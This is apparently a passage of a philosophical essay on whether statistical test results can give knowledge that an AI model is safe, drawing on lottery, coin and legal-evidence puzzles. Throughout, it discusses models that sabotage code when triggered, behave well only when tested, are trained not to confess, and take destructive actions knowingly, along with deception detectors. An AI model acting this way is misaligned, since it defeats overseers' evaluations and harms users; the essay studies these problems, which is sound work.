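Blome-Tillmann argues that statistics can sometimes give normic support on their own. Climate change threatens 98% of insects, he says, but not the bark beetle. This exception surely needs explaining. So the figure of 98%, together with the fact that the bark beetle is an insect, normically supports the false claim that climate change threatens it. But if you pick an insect at random and it happens to be a bark beetle, you don't need to explain why you picked one of the few insects that are not under threat.

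The same distinction applies to figures about AI models. Suppose 98% of the models trained by a certain method are harmless, but a developer's model turns out to be dangerous. If the dangerous models differ from the others only in their random seeds, hers is like a winning lottery ticket, and there is nothing more to explain. If they differ in their training data, hers is like the bark beetle, and she should ask what was different about its data. She can't tell from the 98% figure which situation she is in, so she can't tell from it whether she had normic support for believing that her model was harmless.

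Blome-Tillmann's main counterexample is about a bullfight. Again 1,000 people attended and only 300 paid, but this time activists left flyers claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. The organisers sue Luis, a 22-year-old student of political science. Surveys show that 86% of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis paid, we would need an explanation of why someone like him went to a bullfight, but if he gatecrashed in protest, his disapproval would explain why he was there. So the statistics seem to give normic support for his guilt, yet it would be wrong to find against him because of his age and degree.

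Silva reports a good reply to this from a referee. Luis had some reason for being there whether he paid or not. The flyers make one possible reason easier to find, but that doesn't mean his paying would need more explanation than his gatecrashing.

Silva therefore changes the story to avoid the reply. Luis now belongs to a family that has protested at almost every bullfight for 15 years. Security guards know the family's faces and nearly always turn them away, so the family usually gatecrashes. Luis himself has never been to a bullfight. If he paid, we would need an explanation of how he got past the guards, so there does seem to be normic support for his guilt. But it would still be unjust to hold him liable because of what his relatives usually do.

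Blome-Tillmann also considers changing the definition so that evidence normically supports a claim only if the claim explains the evidence. This is too strict, because John's climbing the fence doesn't explain why the organisers issued no tickets. Requiring the claim to explain only part of the evidence is too lenient. If the defendant was the first to gatecrash and the others followed him, his gatecrashing explains why so few people paid, even if the court has no evidence that he led them. Blome-Tillmann concludes that courts should look for knowledge itself instead of trying to define a special kind of evidence.

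### DNA matches and a sister's testimony

Smith's 2021 paper on the criminal standard answers a different critic, Marcello Di Bello, who argued that the theory would rule out too many convictions. Police sometimes find a suspect by searching a DNA database, with no other evidence against them. Smith accepts that such a match does not give normic support, because an innocent person's DNA could match by chance. Di Bello replied that fingerprints and eyewitness identifications also rest on features that two people might share, so they should not give normic support either.

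Smith accepts this for fingerprints. In 2004, FBI experts matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to a lawyer in Oregon, and the authorities held him for two weeks before Spanish police found another suspect whose prints matched. But Smith denies that most eyewitness identifications work like this. Suppose a woman testifies that she was having dinner with her brother when he attacked another diner. She is identifying someone she knows, not checking a stranger against a description. If she is wrong, she must be lying or deluded, or an impostor must have fooled her.

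A clean run is more like a description than like the sister's testimony. It shows that a model behaved well in 10,000 situations, and a dangerous model could fit that description by chance. A clean run is even more like a DNA search if the developer trained many versions and kept the first one that passed.

Smith also mentions a weaker relation. Evidence gives a claim approximate normic support if, were the claim false despite the evidence, there would very probably be a special explanation. A DNA match might qualify, because a false match is much more likely to come from a laboratory error or a planted sample than from chance. The prison yard figures would not qualify. This standard seems more realistic for AI models, since their outputs are partly random and no developer can be sure that every failure would have a special explanation.

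### The mother who always locks her car

Silva's own solution starts from cases where statistics seem good enough. He has seen his mother lock her car thousands of times and knows she almost always intends to lock it. When she tells him on the phone that she is at the grocery store, he concludes that her car is locked. If it isn't, there must be some reason. Perhaps she was in a hurry or pressed the wrong button on her remote. Silva's evidence is statistical, like the ticket holder's, but he learns something about his mother's character from it.

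More precisely, he learns from it that she has what he calls a goal-directed disposition. Some things are good examples of their kind only if they have certain dispositions. A good toaster is disposed to toast bread and a good heart to pump blood, so Silva calls toasting a goal of toasters and pumping a goal of hearts. A thing has a goal-directed disposition when it has a goal and is disposed to achieve it. People who are functioning properly are disposed to do what they have chosen to do. Since Silva's mother regularly chooses to lock her car, she has a goal-directed disposition to lock it.

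A thing can regularly do something that isn't one of its goals. A beating heart makes a whooshing sound, but a heart that pumped silently would not be defective. Likewise, a fair lottery very rarely picks the number 12, but it isn't malfunctioning when it does. So the odds give the ticket holder no evidence that the lottery has a goal-directed disposition that would make her losing normal.

Silva proposes that a civil court should require normic support that comes from knowledge of a goal-directed disposition. This protects Luis, because the court knows at most that children tend to take on their parents' causes, and so that Luis was disposed to become someone who gatecrashes bullfights. It doesn't know that he became one. The police officer's testimony about John still counts, because people have a goal-directed disposition to see correctly what is in front of them.

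### A model that passes 10,000 tests and then does harm

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests and then sabotages a program. Whether the sabotage needs explaining depends on what the evaluator knew about the model. If she knew that it fails at random about once in a million tasks, the sabotage needs no explanation, because some tasks were bound to go wrong and this was one of them. In that case, like Smith in the next room, she had no normic support for her belief that the next task would go well.

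Suppose instead that the model can send money only through a simple filter that blocks any payment a person has not approved, and that the engineers understand how the filter works. If an unapproved payment goes out, someone must have switched the filter off, found a way round it or made a mistake in the code. The evaluator therefore has normic support for believing that no unapproved payment will go out, even if the chance of someone switching the filter off is greater than one in a million.

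A tendency that a model learned in training usually falls between these cases. Developers may know that they trained it to refuse a certain kind of request, and that it refused 10,000 times, without knowing what makes it refuse. If it then complies, the cause may be an attacker's unusual prompt, which would be a special explanation. Or the model, which generates text partly at random, may just have produced an unlikely answer. As long as that is a real possibility, a doubt about the model's next answer can be passive. As developers better understand what makes the model refuse, they can attribute fewer of its failures to chance.

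In his answer to another of Vogel's puzzles, Smith rejects the kind of reasoning that would treat the clean run as normic support for a claim about the failure rate. If the model failed once in 100 tests on average, the chance of 10,000 passes in a row would be less than 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>, so such a run may seem to need explaining. In the puzzle, Sue buys one ticket each year in a lottery with 100 tickets. It seems that we can know she won't win 50 years in a row, but not that she will lose a single lottery with 10<sup>100</sup> tickets, although the odds are the same. Smith thinks this apparent difference is an illusion. People tend to assume that a striking pattern can't be due to chance, but 50 wins are just one of 10<sup>100</sup> equally likely outcomes.

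If Smith is right about Sue, then 10,000 tests without a failure justify believing only that the failure rate is very probably below one in 100, not that it is below one in 100. This seems too strict, because it would rule out most of what people think they know from samples. The philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow avoid this result by using a different idea of normality, on which a very misleading sample is abnormal.

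An evaluator can also lose normic support she once had. According to Smith, a witness's testimony normally gives normic support for what she says, but not once a lawyer shows that she had a strong motive to lie, because the motive would explain why her testimony was false. Similarly, if an evaluator learns that her model recognises many of the tests and behaves better when it does, she already has an explanation for how the results could be misleading.

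### Whether training gives a model a goal

Silva's theory seems to offer developers a way to do better. He allows that manufactured things can have goal-directed dispositions, such as a washing machine's disposition to shut off when the water flow is weak. A coding assistant that sabotages code is surely defective, so writing sound code seems to be one of a coding assistant's goals. If training has also given the assistant a disposition to write sound code, that disposition is goal-directed, and sabotage would need explaining just as the mother's unlocked car would.

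One objection is that training may have selected for something other than writing good code. Training strengthens whatever earns a good score, and a grader can score only what it can detect. Writing good code might merely have accompanied passing the grader's checks, as the heart's sound accompanies its pumping. A model that sabotaged code where no grader would notice would still be doing what training had rewarded.

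The best reply is that a manufactured thing gets its goals from what people made it for, so even a badly built toaster is supposed to toast bread. This helps the developer only in part, because that toaster has the goal without the disposition. Silva requires both, and requires us to know that the thing has both. The developer's intentions may settle what the model is supposed to do, but not whether it is disposed to do it.

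A developer who knows only that her company trained the model carefully has evidence much like the court's evidence about Luis's upbringing. The model was likely to acquire good dispositions, but she doesn't yet know that it did. On Silva's view, she could still have some normic support if a dangerous result from such training would need explaining, but not the kind he thinks a court should require.

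So she turns to the tests, where her reasoning can become circular. She can argue that the model won't sabotage code next month because it is disposed to write sound code, as long as she already knows that it has this disposition. But she can't assume that its dispositions are good in order to show that it has no disposition to sabotage code, because the tests were supposed to establish that.

Silva also learned about his mother's disposition by watching her, but he reasoned in one direction, from what she had done to her disposition and then to what she did today. An evaluator can reason in the same way, but her first step is weaker. People lock their cars for a reason, and it is hard to explain why someone would do so thousands of times without having a habit of it. Harmless programs are easier to explain. A model with no settled tendency either way would write many of them, and so would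 a model that sabotages code only when a file contains one particular string.

She could get better evidence by testing for something the model has to do, such as reporting security flaws she has planted in the code. If it reports thousands of them, it must have some disposition to report flaws. But it may be disposed to report them only when the code looks like a test. Silva makes a similar point about a prisoner with a history of attacking guards, who might not be disposed to attack one when he is about to be released.

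Silva also has evidence of what his mother intends. The evaluator would need comparable evidence about her model that does not depend on the same run of tests. Asking the model what it would do would not provide it, because developers can train a model not to confess, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

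## When a sample gives knowledge of what produced it

If a long enough run of tests could reveal her model's dispositions, the evaluator would not need separate evidence about them. The best argument that tests can do this starts from Vogel's example of sixty golfers, who we seem to know will not all get a hole-in-one. *One or Two Puzzles about Knowledge Probability and Conditionals* (Schulz 2021) discusses a puzzle that begins with a similar assumption about coins. If someone tossed a thousand fair coins yesterday and they did not all land heads, you plausibly know that they did not all land heads.

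But a thousand heads is one of 2<sup>1000</sup> equally likely sequences, so believing that it didn't come up looks much like believing that one ticket lost in an enormous lottery. Bacon (2018), in *Inductive Knowledge*, notices this tension and thinks people can know some lottery propositions. Anyone who denies that has to explain why the coin case is different from the lottery.

### The double-headed coin

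Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne, in *Knowing Against the Odds*, argue that if we can ever learn anything interesting about chances, we can learn that a double-headed coin isn't fair by flipping it repeatedly. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, describe a bag that holds one fair coin and one double-headed coin. You take out a coin without looking. It happens to be the double-headed one, and you flip it 100 times and get heads every time.

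A fair coin would do this about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. Surely you now know which coin you have, even though your evidence is logically consistent with the coin being fair.

You have learned both what produced the results and how the next flip will land. Scientists seem to learn about laws of nature in the same way. Bacon gives the example of Gregor Mendel, who crossed purple-flowered pea plants with white-flowered ones. The first generation always had purple flowers. When those plants fertilised themselves, their offspring had purple or white flowers at random, with about three purple for every white. Mendel could not have known beforehand that the first generation would follow a strict rule, but after enough purple flowers he seems to have known that it did. An evaluator hopes to learn in this way what kind of model produced her clean run.

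### From evidence to normality to knowledge

Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, introduce their theory of such knowledge with a man called Bjorn, who steps on a cheap scale that reads 175.4 pounds. The theory works as follows:

1. Take all the possibilities that the person's evidence leaves open. Bjorn's evidence is the reading, which is consistent with his having any weight.
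2. Rank them by how normal they are. It is more normal for the scale to be wrong by one pound than by 20.
3. Exclude those that are sufficiently less normal than what is actually the case. If Bjorn weighs about 175 pounds, this excludes his weighing 155.
4. The person can know whatever is true in all the possibilities that remain. Bjorn can know that his weight is in a range around 175.4 pounds, but not that it is exactly 175.4.

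Smith judges how normal something is by whether it would need explaining. Goodman and Salow instead propose measuring normality by probability. They start with a question, such as "How much does Bjorn weigh?", and treat a possibility as more normal the more probable its answer is on the person's evidence.

They also define "sufficiently". For any possibility, let τ be the total probability of all the possibilities that are no more normal than it, including itself. Then A is sufficiently more normal than B if

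1 − τ(B)/τ(A) ≥ t

where t is a threshold close to 1.

Suppose the question is which coin you took and exactly how it landed. After 100 heads, two answers are left. The double-headed coin is more probable, so its τ is 1. The τ of the fair coin is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, so the left-hand side is almost exactly 1, well above the threshold of 0.99999999 that Goodman and Salow set for this case. 27 heads would have been enough to pass that threshold, and seven would have been enough for a threshold of 0.99.

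The theory also gives the right result for the golfers. Suppose each of the sixty golfers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hole-in-one, and none of them will get one. If the question is which of them will get a hole-in-one, the most normal answer is "none", with a probability of about 94%. "All sixty" is the least normal, at 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>, so you know that it won't happen. With a threshold of 0.99, you also know that at most one golfer will succeed. But you don't know of any particular golfer that she will fail, because there is a 6% chance that someone will succeed, and she is as likely to succeed as anyone else.

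### Who will win, and will I win?

In a fair lottery where a million people hold one ticket each, every answer to "Who will win?" is equally probable, so each has a τ of 1. The formula then gives 1 − 1 = 0, and nobody can exclude any ticket. The same holds for a trillion tickets. This fits Ebert and colleagues' finding that longer odds did not make people more willing to say that Harry knew he had lost.

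On this theory, high probability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. Smith's *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* illustrates this with 100 fair coins and a threshold of 0.9. If the question is how many will land heads, the theory allows you to believe that the number will be between 42 and 58, but not that it will be between 44 and 100. The second range is also more than 90% likely, but that belief isn't allowed because the range includes 57 heads and leaves out 43, which is just as normal.

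The result for lotteries depends on which question we ask. "Will my ticket win?" has only two answers, and "no" is 99.9999% likely. With a threshold of 0.99, a ticket holder who has lost therefore knows that she has lost. Goodman and Salow recognise that for a yes-or-no question like this, knowledge requires only truth and a high enough probability. They suggest that one might deny that any conversation raises such a question, and say that what determines the question is an urgent topic for further research.

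This is a serious gap for applying the theory to AI, because "Is this model dangerous?" is a question of this kind. On the theory, an evaluator could know that her model is safe merely by being right about something very probable. In the saboteur's lottery of 1,000 models, she would know that model 1 is harmless if she asked whether the saboteur had tampered with it, but not if she asked which model the saboteur had tampered with.

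The choice of question also matters when she combines results. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harm, and for each there is an independent 99.9% chance that her model doesn't tend to cause it. With a threshold of 0.99, if the model is harmless, she can know that it doesn't tend to cause each kind of harm, as long as she asks about one kind at a time. But there is about a 10% chance that it tends to cause at least one of them, so if she asks which harms it tends to cause, she doesn't know that the answer is "none". Goodman and Salow treat the preface paradox in the same way. An author can know most of the claims in her book, each in answer to its own question, even if there is no single question in answer to which she knows them all. When deciding whether to release a model, the relevant question is presumably the one that covers every serious harm.

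### Alice's 999 tickets

Goodman and Salow found a problem in their own definition. Suppose Alice holds 999 tickets in a lottery, and each of a million other people holds 1,000. If the question is who will win, Alice is the least probable winner, so her τ is about one in a million. Everyone else is tied, with a τ of 1. With a threshold of 0.99, you can know that Alice will lose but not that any of the others will. Suppose Bob also enters, with 1,001 tickets, and loses. It seems odd that you could know in advance that Alice will lose but not that Bob will, when they differ by only two tickets.

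Their remedy is a second condition. For A to be sufficiently more normal than B, A's answer must also be much more probable than B's, by the same threshold:

1 − probability(B)/probability(A) ≥ t

Alice is 99.9% as likely to win as anyone with 1,000 tickets, so by this test you don't know that she will lose. Goodman and Salow prefer the stricter definition but leave it out of their main discussion for simplicity.

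Evaluators should also prefer the stricter definition. Suppose that in the saboteur's lottery, only model 1 has passed the test that exposes the tampered model half the time, and it has passed only once. If the question is which model the saboteur tampered with, model 1's τ is 1 in 1,999. With a threshold of 0.99, the simple definition implies that the evaluator knows model 1 is harmless after this one weak test. Under the stricter definition she needs seven passes, because model 1 must be less than one-hundredth as likely as each of the others to be the tampered one.

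### The emeralds of New Mexico

Bacon starts from a puzzle about when we gain inductive knowledge. Suppose there are 1,000 emeralds, each green or blue, and the 100 you look at are all green. In fact a law of nature makes all emeralds green, and you now seem to know this. The puzzle is whether, before you looked, you could rule out that those 100 would all be green by chance.

If you couldn't rule out beforehand that the sample would be all green by chance, it is hard to see how looking helped, because finding that it is all green makes that coincidence more likely. In the coin example, seeing 100 heads roughly doubles the probability that the coin is fair and landed heads every time. Dorr and colleagues found it plausible that nobody can infer a conclusion from new evidence in this way if, for all they knew beforehand, the evidence would be true and the conclusion false. One of those colleagues,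 Goodman, later changed his mind. He and Salow accept that if the question is exactly how the coin will land, you can rule out the coincidence only after you see the flips. On their view, if the question is only which coin it is and how many heads there will be, you know in advance that a fair coin won't land heads every time.

Bacon mainly develops the view that we have such knowledge in advance. On his account, what you can rule out depends on what would have happened without a law. Suppose each emerald would then have had some particular colour. To know that there is a law, you have to find more than a certain number of emeralds, say ten, that would have had a different colour without it. This is usually easy, because about half of any 100 emeralds would have been blue.

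He compares this to looking for lost keys, which are either in the house or in the car. If you don't find them on the table or the mantelpiece, you can know that they are in the car, provided they would have been in one of those places had they been in the house. But if your daughter likes to throw them behind the sofa, you can't know this without looking there too.

In Bacon's main example, aliens visited New Mexico millions of years ago and vaporised every crystal that wasn't green. Today Anna examines 100 emeralds in California and Beth examines 100 in New Mexico. Neither has heard of the aliens, and all the emeralds they examine are green. Bacon thinks Anna can know that it is a law that all emeralds are green, but Beth can't, because the emeralds she examined would have been green even if there were no such law.

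Since Anna and Beth have the same kind of evidence, Bacon concludes that no straightforwardly probabilistic account can be right. Goodman and Salow's theory partly answers this, because it never excludes a possibility that is at least as normal as the actual one. If the question includes whether aliens came, Beth's situation is very abnormal, and one in which aliens came and there is no law may be just as normal, in which case she can't exclude it. But if the question leaves out the aliens, the theory gives the same result for her as for Anna. Bacon's account gives the right result without anyone having to ask about aliens, which is an advantage when the danger is something the evaluator hasn't thought of.

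Bacon's reasoning also connects the sensitivity and safety conditions. Beth lacks knowledge because there could easily have been no law, and her emeralds would still have been green without one.

### Knowing only the probability

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still say that after 100 heads you know only that the coin is almost certainly double-headed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman dismissed inductive knowledge as "unattainable", and Smith tentatively defends a similar position about justified belief. Smith thinks that before someone flips 100 fair coins, you can justifiably believe that 100 heads is extremely unlikely, but not that it won't happen.

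He argues for this with another lottery, in which 100 coin flips select the winner and each sequence belongs to one ticket. Suppose he can justifiably believe that between 42 and 58 flips will land heads. If his ticket has a sequence with 59 heads and his friend's has one with 58, he should believe that his own will lose while his friend's might win, so he should be willing to pay to swap. But paying would be irrational, because the two tickets have the same chance of winning.

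Goodman and Salow could reply that the tickets change the question to which sequence will come up, and that we can't rule out either ticket when that is the question. This avoids the irrational swap, but it means that someone who knows roughly how many heads there will be can lose that knowledge when a lottery organiser hands out tickets.

The sceptical view has worse consequences. Dorr and colleagues imagine a leaf on a maple tree that loses all its leaves every winter. If the leaf is on the tree at any hour, it will very probably still be there an hour later. Surely you know that it will have fallen by February. But it could stay on through a long series of lucky hours, just as a fair coin could keep landing heads. If you can't know that such a series won't happen, you know very little about the future.

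Goodman and Salow add that errors in measuring instruments come partly from many small chance events, so the same scepticism implies that Bjorn can't learn his weight from a scale. Smith acknowledges this threat. A sceptic who replies that we at least know the chances faces a similar problem, because we learn about chances from samples. If you can't learn from 100 heads that a coin is double-headed, it is hard to see how you could learn from them its chance of landing heads. The sceptic can consistently say that we know only which claims our evidence makes probable, but then an evaluator would know no more about her model's failure rate than about its dispositions. It seems better to accept that you know the coin is double-headed and to ask how closely AI models resemble it.

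### Other coins in the bag

A model with no dangerous disposition never fails, just as the double-headed coin never lands tails. Whether you can know from 100 heads that you have the double-headed coin depends on the other coin in the bag.

| The other coin | Chance that yours is double-headed after 100 heads | Heads you need to know it, with a threshold of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lands heads half the time | All but about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 7 |
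| Lands tails once in a million flips | 50.0025% | About 4.6 million |
| Lands heads whenever someone watches | 50% | No number is enough |

Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities here, just as it does for the three rivals to a safe model. The theory also determines what you can know. For the coin that lands tails once in a million flips, the two possibilities are almost equally normal after 100 heads, so you can't exclude either.

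If the question is simply how the next flip will land, you can know that it will land heads without knowing which coin you have. If the other coin lands tails once in a million flips, the chance of tails on your next flip is about 1 in two million. Likewise, an evaluator could know that her model's next output will be harmless without knowing whether the model has a dangerous disposition.

But this knowledge disappears if you ask when, if ever, the coin will first land tails in its next million flips. There is about a 32% chance that it will land tails at some point, and the first tails is as likely to come on the next flip as on any other. So you can't rule out that the next flip will be tails, just as a ticket holder can't rule out that her own ticket will win. With the coin that lands heads whenever someone watches, you know that the next flip you watch will be heads, but you have learned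 nothing about the flips you don't watch.

### What the evaluator needs to know beforehand

In the original example, someone tells you what is in the bag. An evaluator isn't given the equivalent, which would be a list of the ways her model could have turned out, given what she knows about its training.

Suppose a bag holds 5,000 double-headed coins, 4,999 fair coins, and one coin that lands heads whenever someone watches. You take one coin and watch it land heads 100 times. The chance that it is double-headed rises from 50% to 99.98%. If the question is what kind of coin you have, and it is in fact double-headed, you know that it is.

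If the question is instead which of the 10,000 coins you have, you can still exclude every fair coin, because 100 heads would have been an astonishing coincidence. But you can't exclude the coin that lands heads whenever someone watches, because it is exactly as probable as any one of the double-headed coins. The flips are no evidence against it, so your only reason for dismissing it is that there is just one such coin in the bag, which puts you in the same position as a lottery ticket holder.

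If the evaluator can exclude a dangerous possibility only by grouping all the harmless ones together, her tests may have contributed nothing to excluding it. For the tests to contribute, she needs to know beforehand that any dangerous model she could realistically have ended up with would have failed them often, as a fair coin often lands tails. She also needs a reason to think that her model isn't one that behaves well only when tested, and the rarity of such models isn't enough. For example, she might know that nobody with access to the training data could have planted a trigger.

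She is much closer to the favourable case if she makes a claim about the failure rate, because the possibilities she has to rule out are then models that fail fairly often, and her tests are good at exposing those. Goodman and Salow point out that on their theory you can learn how many sides of a die are red by rolling it enough times. Similarly, suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests that resemble its real use. If it failed on average at least once in 1,000 tests, its chance of passing them all would be at most 1 in 22,000. Unless she had strong reason beforehand to expect a failure rate that high, she can know that the rate is below one in 1,000, provided it is in fact well below that.

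She still has to know that the tests resemble real use. Bjorn faces a similar problem, because he can't tell from the reading on his scale how reliable the scale is. Goodman and Salow suggest that he could find out by repeatedly weighing objects of known weight. The evaluator's nearest equivalent to those objects is models with planted faults, but a model, unlike a known weight, may behave differently when someone is testing it.

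## Explanation and evidence from inside the model

Bjorn's scale reads about 175 pounds because he weighs about 175 pounds. An evaluator would like to say that her model passed its tests because it is harmless. But if it passed because it recognised them as tests, its harmlessness doesn't explain the result, even if it is harmless. Explanationists think a true belief is knowledge when the person holds it because it is true. *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True* (Bogardus and Perrin, 2020) makes this more exact by requiring that the truth of the belief play a crucial role in explaining why the person holds it.

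To find out what plays a crucial role, they adapt a test from the philosopher of science Michael Strevens. They start with a full explanation of the belief, then remove details or make them more general for as long as what is left still explains the belief. Whatever they can't remove made a difference. If you see a computer and believe there is one in front of you, they can remove the colour of the desk from the explanation. The computer has to stay, because otherwise nothing explains why it looks to you as if there is one.

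Bogardus and Perrin use an atomic clock to separate their theory from the sensitivity and safety conditions. A radioactive isotope beside the clock will freeze the display at 8:22 when it decays, which could happen at any moment but hasn't yet. A woman walks in at 8:22, reads the clock and believes that it is 8:22. If she had come a minute earlier or later, she might well have found the display frozen and formed the same belief, so her belief is neither sensitive nor safe. Bogardus and Perrin find it obvious that she knows the time, since she believes it is 8:22 because it is 8:22.

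### Losing tickets and printed results

A ticket holder's knowledge of the number of tickets and her reasoning about the odds explain her belief that she lost. Whether her ticket actually lost plays no part in the explanation. If she reads the result in a newspaper, the draw explains what the newspaper printed, and that explains her belief. Bogardus and Perrin think courts care about the same difference, and that courts prefer "a likely link to truth, rather than a link to likely truth".

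Zhao argues that this theory explains lottery cases better than any condition about other possible worlds. The players in his counterexamples to sensitivity and safety are in unusual situations, but none of them has checked the result, so losing doesn't explain why any of them believes that they lost. The theory also allows that Cindy knows she is unlikely to win, because the way the lottery works explains both why she is unlikely to win and why she thinks so.

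Zhao considers an awkward case in which Little Tom asks whether his father's lottery ticket has won. His father checks and finds that it lost but, to spare Tom's feelings, tells him only that the chance of winning is very low. Tom concludes from the odds that the ticket lost. He doesn't know that it did, yet the loss is part of why he believes it. Zhao replies that the loss isn't prominent enough in the explanation, because the father's wish to spare Tom's feelings matters more. This is not very convincing. The father had reason to spare Tom's feelings only because the ticket lost, so the loss seems to pass Strevens's test. A better reply might be that the fact has to explain the belief through the evidence the person relies on. Tom relies on the odds, which would have been the same if the ticket had won.

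### Tomorrow's sunrise

Knowledge of the future is a harder problem for explanationists. Tomorrow's sunrise can't be the reason you believe today that the sun will rise. Bogardus and Perrin answer in two steps:

1. The sun rises every day, which explains why you have seen it rise so often, and this explains why you believe that it rises every day. So you know that it does.
2. You deduce that it will rise tomorrow. Deduction lets you "see" the conclusion in the premises, as you see the picture when you finish a jigsaw, so you believe the conclusion because it is true.

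Zhao gives the same answer for Sosa's rubbish chute. The best explanation of Sosa's experience is that bags normally reach the basement, which entails that today's bag will arrive if nothing abnormal happens. The ticket holder's general belief is only that each ticket has a low chance of winning, which doesn't entail that hers lost.

The second step is doubtful. An earlier explanationist, Alan Goldman, imagined an owl on a flagpole four feet high and a mouse on the ground three feet from its base. Someone who knows these distances works out that the animals are five feet apart. The two known distances and Pythagoras's theorem explain the belief. The five-foot distance doesn't seem to explain anything, and comparing deduction to sight doesn't change that. *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025) presents two counterexamples that also concern deduction.

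Goldman later allowed a belief to count as knowledge if the fact and the belief have a common explanation. For example, the earth's rotation explains both the sunrises you have seen and tomorrow's. Bogardus and Perrin would prefer to keep their slogan, but Goldman's version seems better. It is also closer to what an evaluator needs, because a model's future behaviour can't explain today's test results, but something inside the model might explain both.

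Bogardus and Perrin make another concession that matters more for AI. They say that if your boss promises you a raise next year, you come to know only that you will get one unless something strange happens. Most people could accept that about a raise, or about a bag of rubbish. But an evaluator may worry that a strange string in a file will make her model sabotage code, and she hasn't ruled that out if she knows only that it won't do so unless something strange happens.

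### Explaining an absence

An absence can explain a belief if you have looked in the right place. When you open the fridge and see no milk, you believe there is none because there is none. But if we explain a clean test run by saying that the model has no dangerous disposition, we can replace this with the more general claim that the model behaves well in situations like those in the tests, and still fully explain the run. The general claim doesn't cover what the model would do elsewhere, so by Strevens's test, the model's harmlessness doesn't explain the evaluator's belief that it is harmless.

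This argument may also rule out ordinary inductive knowledge. "The emeralds in these mines are green" explains what a geologist has seen as well as "all emeralds are green" does. But an explanationist can reply that traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal make emeralds green everywhere, and that this explains the geologist's sample. The evaluator similarly needs grounds for thinking that what makes the model behave well in the tests would also make it behave well outside them.

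In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued for a related requirement in law, that a court needs evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in the individual case. If a witness says that a red cab caused an accident, the colour of that cab helps explain why she says so. If the only evidence is that most cabs in town are red, the accident did not help produce that evidence, and a court that blamed a red cab would be right only by luck. Gardiner quotes an earlier expression of the idea, a 1902 judgment in which Maine's highest court held that the odds on a throw of dice are no evidence at all of how the dice landed.

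A causal connection isn't enough, though. In Gardiner's version of the prison yard case, security footage shows that 99 of 100 prisoners rioted, and officials charge Ryan, who did riot. His rioting helped produce the footage, so the evidence is causally connected to his guilt. But it is equally good evidence against the one prisoner who refused to take part. Strevens's test gives a plausible account of what is missing. "Nearly everyone rioted" is enough to explain why the officials believe that Ryan did, so the explanation doesn't need to mention his own part in the riot.

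Figures about other companies' models are like the count of red cabs, because they don't come from the case in question. Test results do come from the model in question, but they lack the right connection to its harmlessness if a dangerous model would have produced the same results. Training data offer a connection in the other direction, because they help cause a model's dispositions. If a developer traces a bad tendency to one batch of examples, retrains the model without that batch and finds the tendency gone, she has good evidence that the batch caused it. Finding nothing wrong with the data is weaker evidence, since Claude was able to write harmful data that passed a screen like Anthropic's.

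### Reading a model's internal states

A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforming them layer by layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model for this purpose. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

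Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers had to check these findings with independent methods, because the training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the numbers and doesn't directly reward true ones. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without the model's training data.

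Anthropic also used internal evidence to assess Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic's analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. Anthropic released the model even though this finding counts against the more comforting explanation that the model didn't realise it was doing anything wrong.

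Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such an assessment fits into a larger argument. It concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the appeal to earlier models is close to a base rate. The company therefore claims a high probability, not knowledge. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Models' behavior in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, as the August report had already discussed.

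Unlike these case studies, detectors have an error rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple detector to tell from a Llama model's activations whether the model's answers were deceptive. When they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They didn't think this was good enough for a robust defence.

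Suppose an answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being deceptive. A detector catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If it doesn't flag this answer, the chance that the answer is deceptive falls to about 1 in 9,800. A known error rate doesn't by itself put the evaluator in the position of someone holding one of 9,800 lottery tickets, even though the odds are about the same. Most of Turri and Friedman's respondents said that Ellen, having seen the news, knew she had lost, even though she remembered how often newscasters misreport the number.

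According to explanationists, the evaluator can know that the answer is honest if its honesty is why the detector didn't flag it. She doesn't have to understand how the detector works, but without that understanding she may be unable to tell whether it would work on a new model, which might deceive people by a process the detector doesn't respond to. If her only reason for dismissing this possibility is that the detector classified 99% of earlier examples correctly, she is relying on statistical evidence again.

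The larger problem is that a model has activations only while it is processing something. A detector that reads them during tests covers only the situations in those tests. If the tests never include the trigger for sabotage, there may be nothing for the detector to find. To learn what the model would do in untested situations, researchers would have to work it out from the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

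Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on that kind of full understanding. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards catching misaligned thinking that models don't put into words and finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. The change makes sense for a company with incidents to investigate, but finding out why a model did something harmful is easier than showing that nothing in it would ever do harm.

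### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

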